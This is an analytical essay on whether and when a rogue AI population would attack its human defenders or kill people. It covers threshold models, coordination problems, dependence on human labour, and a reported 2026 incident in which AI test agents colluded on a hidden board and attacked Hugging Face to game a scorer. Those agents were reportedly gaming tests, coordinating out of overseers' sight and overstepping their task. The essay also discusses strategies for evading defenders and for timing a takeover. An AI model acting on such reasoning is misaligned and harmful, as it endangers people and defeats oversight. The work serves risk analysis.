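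The estimates combine three causes of death:

- Industrial expansion after the takeover, which might make Earth uninhabitable, has a 15% chance of causing extinction and kills about 30% of people on average.
- The takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.
- AIs that actively want people dead add perhaps an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

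Relative power during the conflict most directly affects deaths from the takeover itself, including deaths in failed attempts. Deaths from industrial expansion come later, because only AIs that have already won can expand without regard for people. A very strong AI population might therefore have less reason to kill its opponents but still cause more deaths in the end.

### What an all-powerful population would gain by killing

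Once people can no longer threaten an AI population, fear of shutdown gives it no reason to kill them. Goldstein thinks models of war stop being useful at this point, because the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the gap in power grows. People don't weigh their chances of winning a war against ants before stepping on an anthill. The costly lottery model of war can explain why a population that is certain to win might fight, but not whether the losers would survive.

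Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them, partly to use the energy stored in living things. He and Benson-Tilsen estimate in a paper that the living things on an average square metre of land hold about as much energy as that land receives from ten days of sunlight. An AI could get far more energy from the rest of the solar system, but it would have no reason not to take this energy too. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, Earth would freeze.

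Soares also thinks people would remain slightly dangerous, because they could build a second AI strong enough to compete with the one that had beaten them. He expects killing them to be easier for an AI than monitoring them forever. Another commenter on the post replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using very little of its resources.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, responded to Soares's post with a guess that killing people would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of the gain comes from speed, because keeping Earth fit for people might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. He also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity.

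Because an AI would have so little to gain, even a very slight preference about people could decide whether they live. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend much more than this on things they hardly care about. An AI might likewise let people live because it cared about them very slightly, or kill them because it disliked them very slightly.

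Christiano still thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. He expects most of the danger to come from conflict. AIs fighting one another might take what people need to live, and a weak AI might have no way to make people harmless except by killing them. His view supports both parts of the hypothesis, because killing could be very useful to an AI population while it might still lose, but almost useless once it no longer could.

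Soares was answering a narrower question, about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He doubts that developers could make an AI care even slightly about people in the right way, and thinks this is almost as hard as getting it to share human values fully. He thinks it's fairly likely that an AI would care a little about something like people, but this might lead it to replace people with an imitation it preferred.

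Greenblatt is more optimistic. He gives about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least some small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that this motive would exist and be strong enough to prevent mass deaths from industrial expansion. It might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, since a month's delay could then matter a great deal to them. In a comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but later added that he thought this notably less likely than that.

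An average death toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity dies, or that there is an even chance that everyone dies or everyone survives. One critic of Greenblatt's notes expects something closer to the second. The critic gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or keeps only a few people in captivity, a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AI does take over, the critic expects about 89% of people to die on average.

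The critic argues that people wouldn't just watch an AI make Earth uninhabitable. They would fight, and they would either win before the AI was strong enough or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids also protect people well until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. As an analogy, the critic notes that about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of them.

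The aeroplane analogy is weak because everyone on board is in the same crash, while people live on every continent. Even the Black Death killed only perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. The argument about resistance is better. It also suggests that the danger is greatest while power is contested, since an AI population has more reason to exterminate people who can still fight back than people who can't.

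### Evidence from civil wars

Rebels also have to decide how to treat people while fighting a government that could destroy them. Wood (2010), in *Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians*, tested whether weaker groups kill more civilians, using Uppsala Conflict Data Program records of one-sided violence (deliberate killing of civilians, as opposed to deaths in battle). His statistical analysis found that more capable rebels killed fewer civilians than weaker ones.

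Wood's explanation is that rebels use both violence and protection to get civilians' support. Strong groups can offer their supporters protection and other benefits. Weak groups have less to offer, so they rely more on fear. When governments attacked civilians indiscriminately, weak rebels sharply increased their own violence, while stronger ones used comparatively less.

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that selective killing should be most common where one side is dominant but not fully in control. An armed group wants to kill people who inform on it but depends on other civilians to identify them. Where the group is in full control, few people dare to help the enemy. Where control is evenly divided, civilians are afraid to denounce anyone because the other side may take revenge. Kalyvas compared killings with levels of control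 in villages in the Argolid, a region of Greece, during the civil war of the 1940s, and found broadly this pattern.

Kalyvas also thinks groups kill indiscriminately when they lack the information to identify their enemies, and that this often backfires by driving civilians to the other side. If the same is true of a rogue AI population, it may be more dangerous to bystanders when it doesn't know who is hunting it. But rogue AIs may not need informers, so evenly divided control might restrain them less than it restrains human rebels.

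*Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars* (Azam and Hoeffler, 2002) uses a two-stage game to compare two other reasons for attacking civilians. Soldiers may terrorise them to get loot, or to drive them away so that the enemy has less support and fewer places to hide. A rogue population can steal money without terrorising anyone, so it has less reason to kill for loot. The second reason applies better to a rogue population, because the defenders depend on ordinary people for food, electricity and recruits.

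The most important difference is that Wood's rebels want civilians' support. Later research on conflicts between 1989 and 2009 found that stronger groups killed fewer civilians if they relied on local support, but more if they had other sources of support. A rogue population that sells services to people resembles the groups that relied on local support, while one that lives on stolen computing power resembles the others. Becoming stronger might therefore make the first population less violent and the second more violent.

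Civil wars also provide little evidence about overwhelming power, because rebels who become that strong usually win and form a government. Governments are normally the stronger side, yet according to the Uppsala data, state forces killed about 977,000 civilians in conflicts within states between 1946 and 2022, compared with about 529,000 killed by rebels. But even a brutal government usually needs living people to tax and employ, while a rogue AI population might not.

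## Why many agents may not act as one

The formulas for the attack threshold treat a rogue AI population as a single decision-maker, with one set of aims and one estimate of its chances. A real population would consist of many agents, which might have different information and goals. Even if an attack would be worthwhile for the population as a whole, it might never happen because no agent wants to take part. One agent could also attack when nearly all the others would rather hide.

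### Sharing the gains but not the risks

If some rogue agents removed the human defenders, every rogue agent would be safer, including those that did nothing. The attackers would bear most of the risk, since the defenders would go after them first. An agent that cares only about itself therefore does best if the others attack while it hides.

Suppose a population has 1,000 such agents. Hiding is worth 30 to each of them, and a future without defenders is worth 100, or 70 more. If all of them attack, they have a 50% chance of winning, so each agent adds 0.05 percentage points to that chance. Joining also raises an agent's own chance of destruction by 10 percentage points. An agent that joins therefore gains 0.0005 × 70, or 0.035, and loses 0.1 × 30, or 3. Every agent stays out, although each would be about 32 better off if they all attacked (0.5 × 70 − 3).

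The problem disappears if the agents all want the same outcome and don't mind which of them survive. Each agent then counts the gain to all 1,000 agents, which is 35, and joins. Copies of a single model may or may not be like this. For example, identical copies would compete with each other if each wanted money in its own account.

### One agent can expose the rest

An attack on the defenders probably needs many agents, but a single agent can reveal that the population exists. Even agents that share a goal and are trying to serve it have this problem. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse, which arises when each member of a group can act alone and the others can't undo the result. For example, several scientists might each have to decide whether to publish a discovery that could be misused. Each honestly estimates the net benefit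 of publishing, and some estimates are too high. Publication takes only one scientist, so the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone publishes even if doing so causes more harm than good.

Suppose that attacking now would be a mistake for a rogue population, but each agent has a 5% chance of misjudging this and attacking. If the agents judge independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 40% with ten agents and over 99% with 100. An early attack by an overconfident agent is therefore likely in a large population.

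Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by acting only if most of its members would approve. A hundred rogue agents that followed this rule would almost never attack by mistake. But they would have to vote without the defenders noticing, and one agent that ignored the result could still expose the rest.

An agent could also expose the population without meaning to start a war, for instance by sabotaging a power station or telling a journalist what it is. Suppose there are 100,000 independent agents, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per month of acting openly. The chance that at least one does so in a given month is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%, and over three months it is about 95%. For the population to have a 90% chance of getting through three years without an open act, each agent's monthly chance would have to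 be about 1 in 34 million.

Suppose each open act by an agent gives the defenders a 10% chance of finding and shutting down all the other agents. An average of one such act per month then adds about 10 percentage points to the monthly risk of shutdown. Under the waiting rule, a population with a monthly risk of 1% attacks when its chance of winning reaches 94%. If the risk were 11%, it would attack when that chance reached about 37%. A population that can't control its members therefore has less reason to wait, if it can still decide as a group.

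### Copies that decide alike

The 63% figure depends on the agents acting independently. Copies of one model with the same information might make the same choice at the same time. The table shows how such correlated choices affect a population of 100,000 if each agent still has a 1 in 100,000 chance per month of acting openly.

| How the agents decide | Chance of an open act in a month | Average wait for one | Agents that act at once |
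|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 63% | about 1.6 months | usually one or two |
| In 100 groups of 1,000 identical copies | 0.1% | about 83 years | usually 1,000 |
| All alike | 0.001% | about 8,300 years | 100,000 |

In every row, an average of one agent per month acts openly. When the agents all make the same decision, they act rarely but all at once, so the defenders get no warning from smaller incidents and have to face the whole population.

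The 8,300-year wait shouldn't reassure anyone, because it holds only if the monthly chance never changes. A single piece of news, such as the discovery of a weakness in the defenders' systems, could convince every copy at once that the population would probably win.

Real copies would fall between the extremes. They have the same weights but have seen different messages and worked on different jobs, so they won't always agree. Even slight disagreement matters in a large population, because if 99.9% of 100,000 copies agree to stay hidden, 100 do not.

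### A population with mixed aims

The *AI 2027* Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario built for forecasting, gives an example of a varied population. Its percentages are guesses. The last column of the table is inferred from the agents' aims and is not part of the scenario.

| Aim | Share | Number of agents | Likely attitude to a war on the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | Against, because it would end their income |
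| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Depends on the governments that equipped them |
| Other aims | 7% | 7,000 | Mixed, since some want to help as many people as possible |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | In favour |

A count of 100,000 greatly overstates this population's strength. If only the 3,000 destructive agents would fight, only their relative power matters, and other rogues may be working against them. For example, an agent that lives by selling services has good reason to send the police an anonymous tip about a plot that would lead to a worldwide search for rogue AIs.

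The destructive agents could still do the most to expose the population. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of acting openly, and each of the other 97,000 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The chance that at least one agent acts openly in a month is then about 95%, compared with about 9% without the destructive agents. The scenario's defenders never fully eliminate this group, partly because other agents keep joining it. For example, some retrain themselves to remove their ethical limits and accidentally acquire harmful tendencies.

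Agents that run the same model can still have different aims. Early in 2027, most of the scenario's rogue agents switch to copies of Agent-2, a leaked frontier model, but they keep working for different people and purposes. The share engaged in cyberwarfare rises from 20% to 25%. Agent-4, a more advanced system that escapes in October 2027, behaves much more like a single actor. It builds a successor, Agent-5, which negotiates a settlement with humanity and receives territory in space. Nobody could have made such a deal with the earlier population, because no agent could speak for the others or make them honor it.

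Variety among rogue AIs makes a united attack less likely but may make mass killing more likely. In his Redwood Research notes on deaths from a takeover, Greenblatt remarks that a wide variety of rogue AIs raises the odds that mass deaths, for example from a pandemic, would suit at least one of them. Such an AI doesn't need the others' agreement. If each kind of rogue AI has an independent 2% chance of having aims that mass death would serve, the chance that at least one kind does is 18% with ten kinds and 87% with 100. Adding more copies of the same kind would not raise this chance.

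The scenario's destructive agents try to cause a catastrophe by attacking power grids and water plants, but most of their attacks fail because the agents are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. Even so, an attack that could never give an AI control might still kill a great many people.

### How rogue agents could decide together

If the agents could make and enforce decisions as a group, they could overcome both free-riding and premature attacks. Goldstein suggests that AIs could find out what most of them want through online polls, pool their money using cryptocurrency, and punish rule-breakers with cyberattacks. He imagines them starting with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. Later they might pay for shared research, set up police forces to protect one another, and raise taxes. Very large companies run by AIs could serve the same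 purpose.

Most of these steps would be hard for a population trying to hide. A strike is meant to be public, and a police force able to resist a small country would attract attention long before it reached that size. Pooling funds and punishing agents by cyberattack are more practical, but investigators can follow payments, and agents that attack one another leave evidence. The organisation a population needs to attack successfully may therefore expose it.

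Goldstein also argues that AIs could fight without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, and poorly coordinated AIs might still disrupt a human government as guerrillas do, especially in a weak state. If they won there, they could set up their own state. He concludes that how the AIs are organized matters less than the structure of the game they are playing. That seems right once the agents are fighting, but it doesn't address how they come to fight. Whether 100,000 agents attack, how large the attack is, and how much warning people get all depend partly on whether the agents are copies with one goal or strangers with different goals.

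A common objection to the idea of AIs uniting is that AIs with different owners would have no reason to trust one another. An agent that received a message proposing a revolt could not easily tell whether it came from another agent or from an investigator posing as one. Better ways of checking would also help human overseers. If one AI could examine another's weights and identify its goals, overseers could probably use the same method to find disloyal AIs before they joined a revolt.

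This objection is strongest for AIs that still work for companies, which can monitor their messages. Rogue agents have no employer watching them, and copies of the same model can also predict what the others would do by considering what they would do themselves. However, defenders who have the same model can use their own copy to infiltrate the group.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how a large group of AI agents behaves when nobody is directing it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 later took part in the attack.

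The group formed quickly. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Another agent later handed out roughly a tenth of all jobs assigned while it was active. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in.

METR found little sign of free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers gave up little, because they already believed that they could not pass their tests. But at least one agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget remaining. Another agent, however, deleted its experiment minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its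 own task too high.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore shows that copies of a model can cooperate quickly without a leader chosen in advance. It is much weaker evidence about a varied population whose members have different developers and have to pay for their own computers. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work together on some tasks, and it believes that this training led to the unauthorised communication.

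The agents' cooperation often broke down. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to ask one another not to interfere with shared work, but some ignored these requests. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which also describes some agents blocking others' work, concludes that the agents were not a perfectly coherent intelligence.

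The agents also trusted one another more than we would expect from the objection about trust. Anyone with access to the board could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, but another agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents, so other agents could manipulate them into doing things they had doubts about. This readiness to trust would help a rogue population organise, but would also make it easier for an investigator to mislead.

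No agent reported the group to a human. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, this would suggest that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting the others. But nearly all were copies of one model, so the result is closer to a single observation of how that model behaves.

The group was nevertheless bad at staying unnoticed. In early July, before the attack, heavy use by agents knocked out the internal OpenAI service they were using to communicate, which led to a security investigation. No agent had decided to expose the others. The agents were lucky that OpenAI's investigators did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. A free population that overloaded a cloud company's systems in this way might be discovered.

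### What the agents wanted

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked, so that they could trick it. They already knew how to produce the answers, but they wrongly thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their results. METR used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. It did not have time to check these results carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions, but both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test.

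OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as unintended consequences of their attempts to solve the tests. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents wanted to hurt people or were waiting until they were strong enough to do so. Some volunteered to have their own runs end, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive.

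But many agents knew they were doing something wrong, and this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The agents didn't need to injure anyone to get what they wanted, so we can't tell from the incident whether they would have refused to.

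Some agents showed restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to use an account that did not belong to it to email a researcher for data access, and asked the board for permission. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent. Agents that copy one another's bad behaviour may also copy restraint, so a few cautious or reckless members could sway whether a rogue population attacks.

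## What level of capability would change the decision

A rogue AI population's chance of winning an open conflict depends on several abilities. One population might be almost impossible to find but unable to hurt anyone. Another might be able to kill millions of people but lose all its computers within a month. Both would have almost no chance of winning, but the second would be far more dangerous.

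Four abilities do most to change the population's decision:

- surviving once the human defenders are hunting it
- causing mass harm
- defeating organised defence, including the defenders' own AI
- self-sufficiency, which means keeping power, chips and machines running without human labour.

None of these is enough by itself to make killing worthwhile for a population that wants to last.

### Surviving a hunt

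A population survives a hunt if enough copies escape to rebuild it. A better chance of surviving makes both attacking and hiding more attractive, as the earlier models implied. But a population that could survive almost any search would have little reason to remove the defenders.

Survival matters more if the survivors are capable enough to recover. In a scenario exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, an AI went openly rogue and the players spent a few months unplugging servers all over the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players judged that they had lost, partly because they had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with it. The outcome reflects what they believed about superintelligent AI. A population of ordinary agents reduced to a few computers would have to start earning money again while everyone was looking for it.

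### Causing mass harm

Bostrom says that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it is superior enough to dominate the whole world. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) argued that people who look only for this advantage may overlook other catastrophes. He introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society, such as a risk of ten million or more deaths. An AI that killed half of humanity before the survivors destroyed it would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

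An AI can have a major advantage without being better than people at everything. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala points out that human-level intelligence is enough to do major damage for anyone authorised to use a nuclear arsenal. He focuses on three "crucial capabilities" that could do such damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The skill an AI would need depends on the world's defences. For example, the same biological knowledge is more dangerous in a world that is slow to notice and treat new diseases.

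Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, make a similar distinction by rating loss-of-control scenarios on severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to stop). Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction. A population that could cause mass harm but not win a war would probably cause the bounded kind.

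A rogue population that can cause mass harm can use that ability as a threat. Suppose the defenders are planning a raid that has a 10% chance of missing some copies, and those copies would respond by killing ten million people. The expected death toll would be one million, so the defenders might well call off the raid. But a hidden population can't make this threat without revealing that it exists, and the defenders might not believe the threat.

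Carrying out the threat to kill ten million people would remove few of the defenders. Ten million is about 0.12% of the world's population, so if the deaths fell evenly, a security team of 1,000 would lose one or two members. The others would have strong reason to find the attacker.

A catastrophe could still help other AIs. Sotala suggests that it could disrupt institutions and make long-term planning harder, so people would be less able to contain the next AI that got out of control. But a population that had already been destroyed would gain nothing from this if it cared only about its own survival.

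### Defeating organised defence

To remove the defenders for good, a rogue AI population has to beat them and the AI working for them, then prevent anyone from replacing them. Many accounts of how an AI could do this assume it is far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that numbers alone could be enough.

He imagines that around 2036 a developer builds the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, he estimates that the developer could use the computing power that trained this AI to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware, or work out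 how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky asks whether AIs all over the world could defeat humanity if they decided to do it together. He doesn't claim that they would want to. They would need places where nobody could shut them down, which he thinks they could get through human allies. They could then build up military equipment or take control of other people's. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about those people even though they had no bodies here.

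*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that this leaves out geopolitics. Countries would be competing fiercely for chips, raw materials and territory, and some might see a world dominated by a single AI as a threat to their existence. Several hundred million copies in one country might therefore face as many AIs elsewhere. Karnofsky answers arguments of this kind by saying that a balance of power between countries doesn't protect people if the AIs on every side are willing to work together. Their willingness is a large assumption, and even a single population of rogue agents may struggle to cooperate.

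The argument also applies much better to AIs that turn against their developer while still running on its computers than to a population that has already left. The several hundred million copies run on the computers that trained the model. A rogue population would not normally control those computers, so it would have to pay for computing or steal it. If one human-equivalent cost $1 an hour to run, a million of them running nonstop would cost about $8.8 billion a year. A population that could earn that much without anyone noticing would already be very powerful.

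Defenders can reduce a rogue AI population's chance of winning before they know it exists. In RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants did not know what the agents wanted. They prioritized rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan drawn up before the crisis. Resilient infrastructure and a good plan are especially valuable because they make an attack less likely to succeed without making it more dangerous for the AI population to hide.

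Even a population that could defeat every defender might still need other people to keep its computers running.

### Keeping the machines running

Language models run on chips that people make and on electricity that people supply. Workers mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and use lithography machines to etch circuits into them. Other people build the data centres and repair the power stations. If all these people died, the computers would gradually stop working.

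Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed in January 2026 that forecasters try to predict when AI will no longer need any of this help. She calls an AI population completely self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, factories, power supplies and robots as well as its software. A model might therefore know exactly how to run a power station and still not be self-sufficient, because it lacked the robots to do the work.

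A population that killed its maintainers too early would shrink. Suppose each year 10% of its computers break down, 20% of the rest lose cooling, and 30% of those still running lose power. About half would still be running at the end of the year (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). At that rate, a million copies would fall to about 33,000 after five years and about 1,000 after ten. These failure rates are illustrative, and the real ones might be much worse in the first few weeks if the electricity grid collapsed.

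The population could slow its decline by improving its software. If the number of copies each computer could run doubled every year, the population would stay at about a million. But Cotra expects such improvements to run out, after which a population can grow only by building more hardware. Over longer periods, it would also have to find new sources of power and materials and protect itself from disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

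An AI has much less reason to kill everyone if its stock of computers would shrink afterward. Take the AI with a patience of 0.99 from the earlier model, and let each step be a year. If it faces a 1% risk of shutdown each year, a life in hiding is worth about 50 years of reward to it. If it killed everyone and its computers then halved every year, its reward would halve too, and its future would be worth only about one year of reward. It should therefore keep hiding even if it is certain to win.

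On the same assumptions, if the attack meant giving up one year of reward, the population would gain from killing its maintainers only if it then lost less than about 0.9% of its computers a year. If the shutdown risk were 10%, the limit would be about 8%. In both cases, breakdown after the attack has to be a smaller danger to the population than shutdown was before it.

Barnett uses this dependence to argue that the first AIs slightly smarter than people won't pose a serious risk of catastrophe. He thinks releasing a deadly virus would make little sense for such an AI. The virus probably wouldn't kill everyone, the AI would need people to maintain its infrastructure, and if people caught the AI, it would lose any physical contest with them.

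One reply is that electricity would last longer than he suggests. Solar panels can work for years with little maintenance, and demand for power would be far lower with no humans alive. An AI would need only one working site to rebuild from, and it could store energy in advance or choose a data centre with its own power supply.

This reply is convincing only for an AI population that already has capable robots or could quickly learn to make them, because it could do a great deal with a few months of electricity. The extra time would be worth very little to agents that can write software but can't replace a broken pump.

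The dependence in Barnett's argument would also protect some people much better than others. An AI population that depends on electricians and chip workers has a strong reason not to kill people in general. It has much less reason to spare the defenders, who are a small group and mostly do other jobs. Dependence would keep it from attacking them only if the fighting would damage its supplies or make the workers refuse to keep working.

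### How many people an AI population needs

An AI population might need some people's labour but not everyone's. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to measure this number and track how it falls. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people the AIs had coerced or won over might be enough to sustain them.

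If 20 million people now work directly on chips and power, the AIs don't directly need about 99.75% of humanity. But those 20 million people need food, medicine, roads and schools, and the people who provide these need other people in turn. So the number of people whose deaths would seriously damage an AI population is probably much larger than the number who do this work directly.

Lee doubts that the number could soon fall to thousands. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and clear blockages in mines, and they have to be near the work. A robot might do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine, but somebody in Chile would have to do the rest. But he thinks an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can replace them. He hopes people wouldn't accept this.

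Cotra thinks complete self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Companies are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, which companies are improving quickly. Lee is more concerned about the hardware. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when they are cut, but a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He remembers thinking six years earlier that small delivery robots were about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't, even though the technology worked.

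Lee also points to tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. She also mentions a route without large robots, in which superintelligent AIs direct laboratory research and develop tiny machines that copy themselves.

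Lee's examples are a good reason to doubt that a technology will spread soon after it first works. They are weaker evidence about the period Cotra expects, in which AI does much of the engineering. We would learn more about self-sufficiency from the number, price and breakdown rate of humanoid robots than from another test of what language models know.

A rogue population probably wouldn't build the robots itself. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The most worrying robots would be mobile, dexterous and able to run capable AI on board. They also note that if robots had taken over repair work, skilled people might be scarce after an attack. Besides making AIs less dependent on people, robots could therefore make people more dependent on AIs.

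To reduce the danger, Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start and favouring specialised ones. Specialised robots might also keep people necessary for longer, since people would still have to do the jobs that none of the robots were designed for.

### What human extinction would require

In 2025 a team at RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team first hypothesized that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

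The team concluded that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team couldn't rule out extinction through engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet, but thought either would be immensely difficult and would not happen by accident.

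According to Vermeer, an AI would have to meet four requirements:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions until it had succeeded.
- It would have to be able to carry on without people, because it would still have to find the survivors after society had begun to collapse.

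The team concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four. The last requirement is close to self-sufficiency, but the reasons for it differ. Barnett argues that an AI needs people for its own survival, while RAND argues that it has to keep running until it has finished killing them, which applies even to an AI that doesn't mind dying.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Taking control might require very few deaths. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

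The objection is right that an attacker rarely has to kill most of its opponents to win. But Germany had an army ready to occupy the country, whereas an AI without robots or human allies might frighten a government into surrendering and then have no way to make anyone obey. Its control would also depend on people's labour, so it would have a reason to keep many of them alive until it could replace them.

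### The dangerous order

Mass harm is probably easier to achieve than victory or self-sufficiency. An attacker may have to succeed only once to kill many people, but to win it has to keep beating defenders who learn from each attack. Self-sufficiency requires mines, factories and power stations, which take years to build however clever the builder is. The table shows what a population that cares about its future could expect as it gained the four abilities in this order.

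| What it can do | If it attacks the defenders | If it kills people at large |
|---|---|---|
| Survive a hunt | It almost certainly fails | It lacks the means |
| Survive and cause mass harm | It probably fails, though a threat might deter a raid | It turns everyone against it and loses people it needs |
| Survive, cause mass harm and defeat organised defence | It gains if its chance of winning is above the attack threshold | It wins, then loses its machines |
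| All of these, and run without people | It gains at lower odds, because war no longer endangers its supplies | It can survive afterwards, though it may gain very little |

In *AI 2027*'s darker ending, the AIs kill people only after robots have built an economy that no longer needs people. We would expect patient AIs to wait until then.

A population that could kill millions but had no prospect of victory would do best to keep hiding. This stage could still be very dangerous for people, because it is the first at which a mistaken, desperate or destructive agent could cause a catastrophe. Better defences against disease and cyberattacks would help here even if they didn't change any AI's motives.

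Sotala gives several reasons why an AI might turn against people long before it could dominate the world. One is that its goals might not require domination. It might want only to act more freely and to protect itself from takeover attempts by stronger AIs. Such an AI needs enough strength to keep others away, which could be much less than ruling them would take.

An AI might also act early because it has rivals. Suppose two AIs could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each should act when its overall chance of success is highest. Under the earlier rule for waiting, a population with a 1% monthly risk of shutdown would attack when its chance of winning reached 94%. If a rival also had a 5% chance each month of taking control first, the population would attack at about 65%.

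An AI with poor prospects might act on far worse odds of success. Sotala describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build AIs that are dangerous but not enormously capable. Many of these AIs suspect that another is stronger. They attack knowing they will probably fail, because they expect an even lower chance of achieving their goals if they wait. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala therefore concludes that the level of capability at which an AI might stop cooperating could be anywhere from very low to very high.

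Some AIs might not need to be self-sufficient because they don't care whether they survive in the long run. A person might tell an AI to kill as many people as possible, or an AI might want one particular result and not care what happens afterward. The collapse of the power grid would not deter either of them. An AI might also accept its own destruction if it expected other AIs to keep pursuing its goals.

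AIs that don't need to win or secure their own future may decide to harm humans once they are able to cause mass harm, so the main argument about relative power doesn't apply to them.

### What current systems can do

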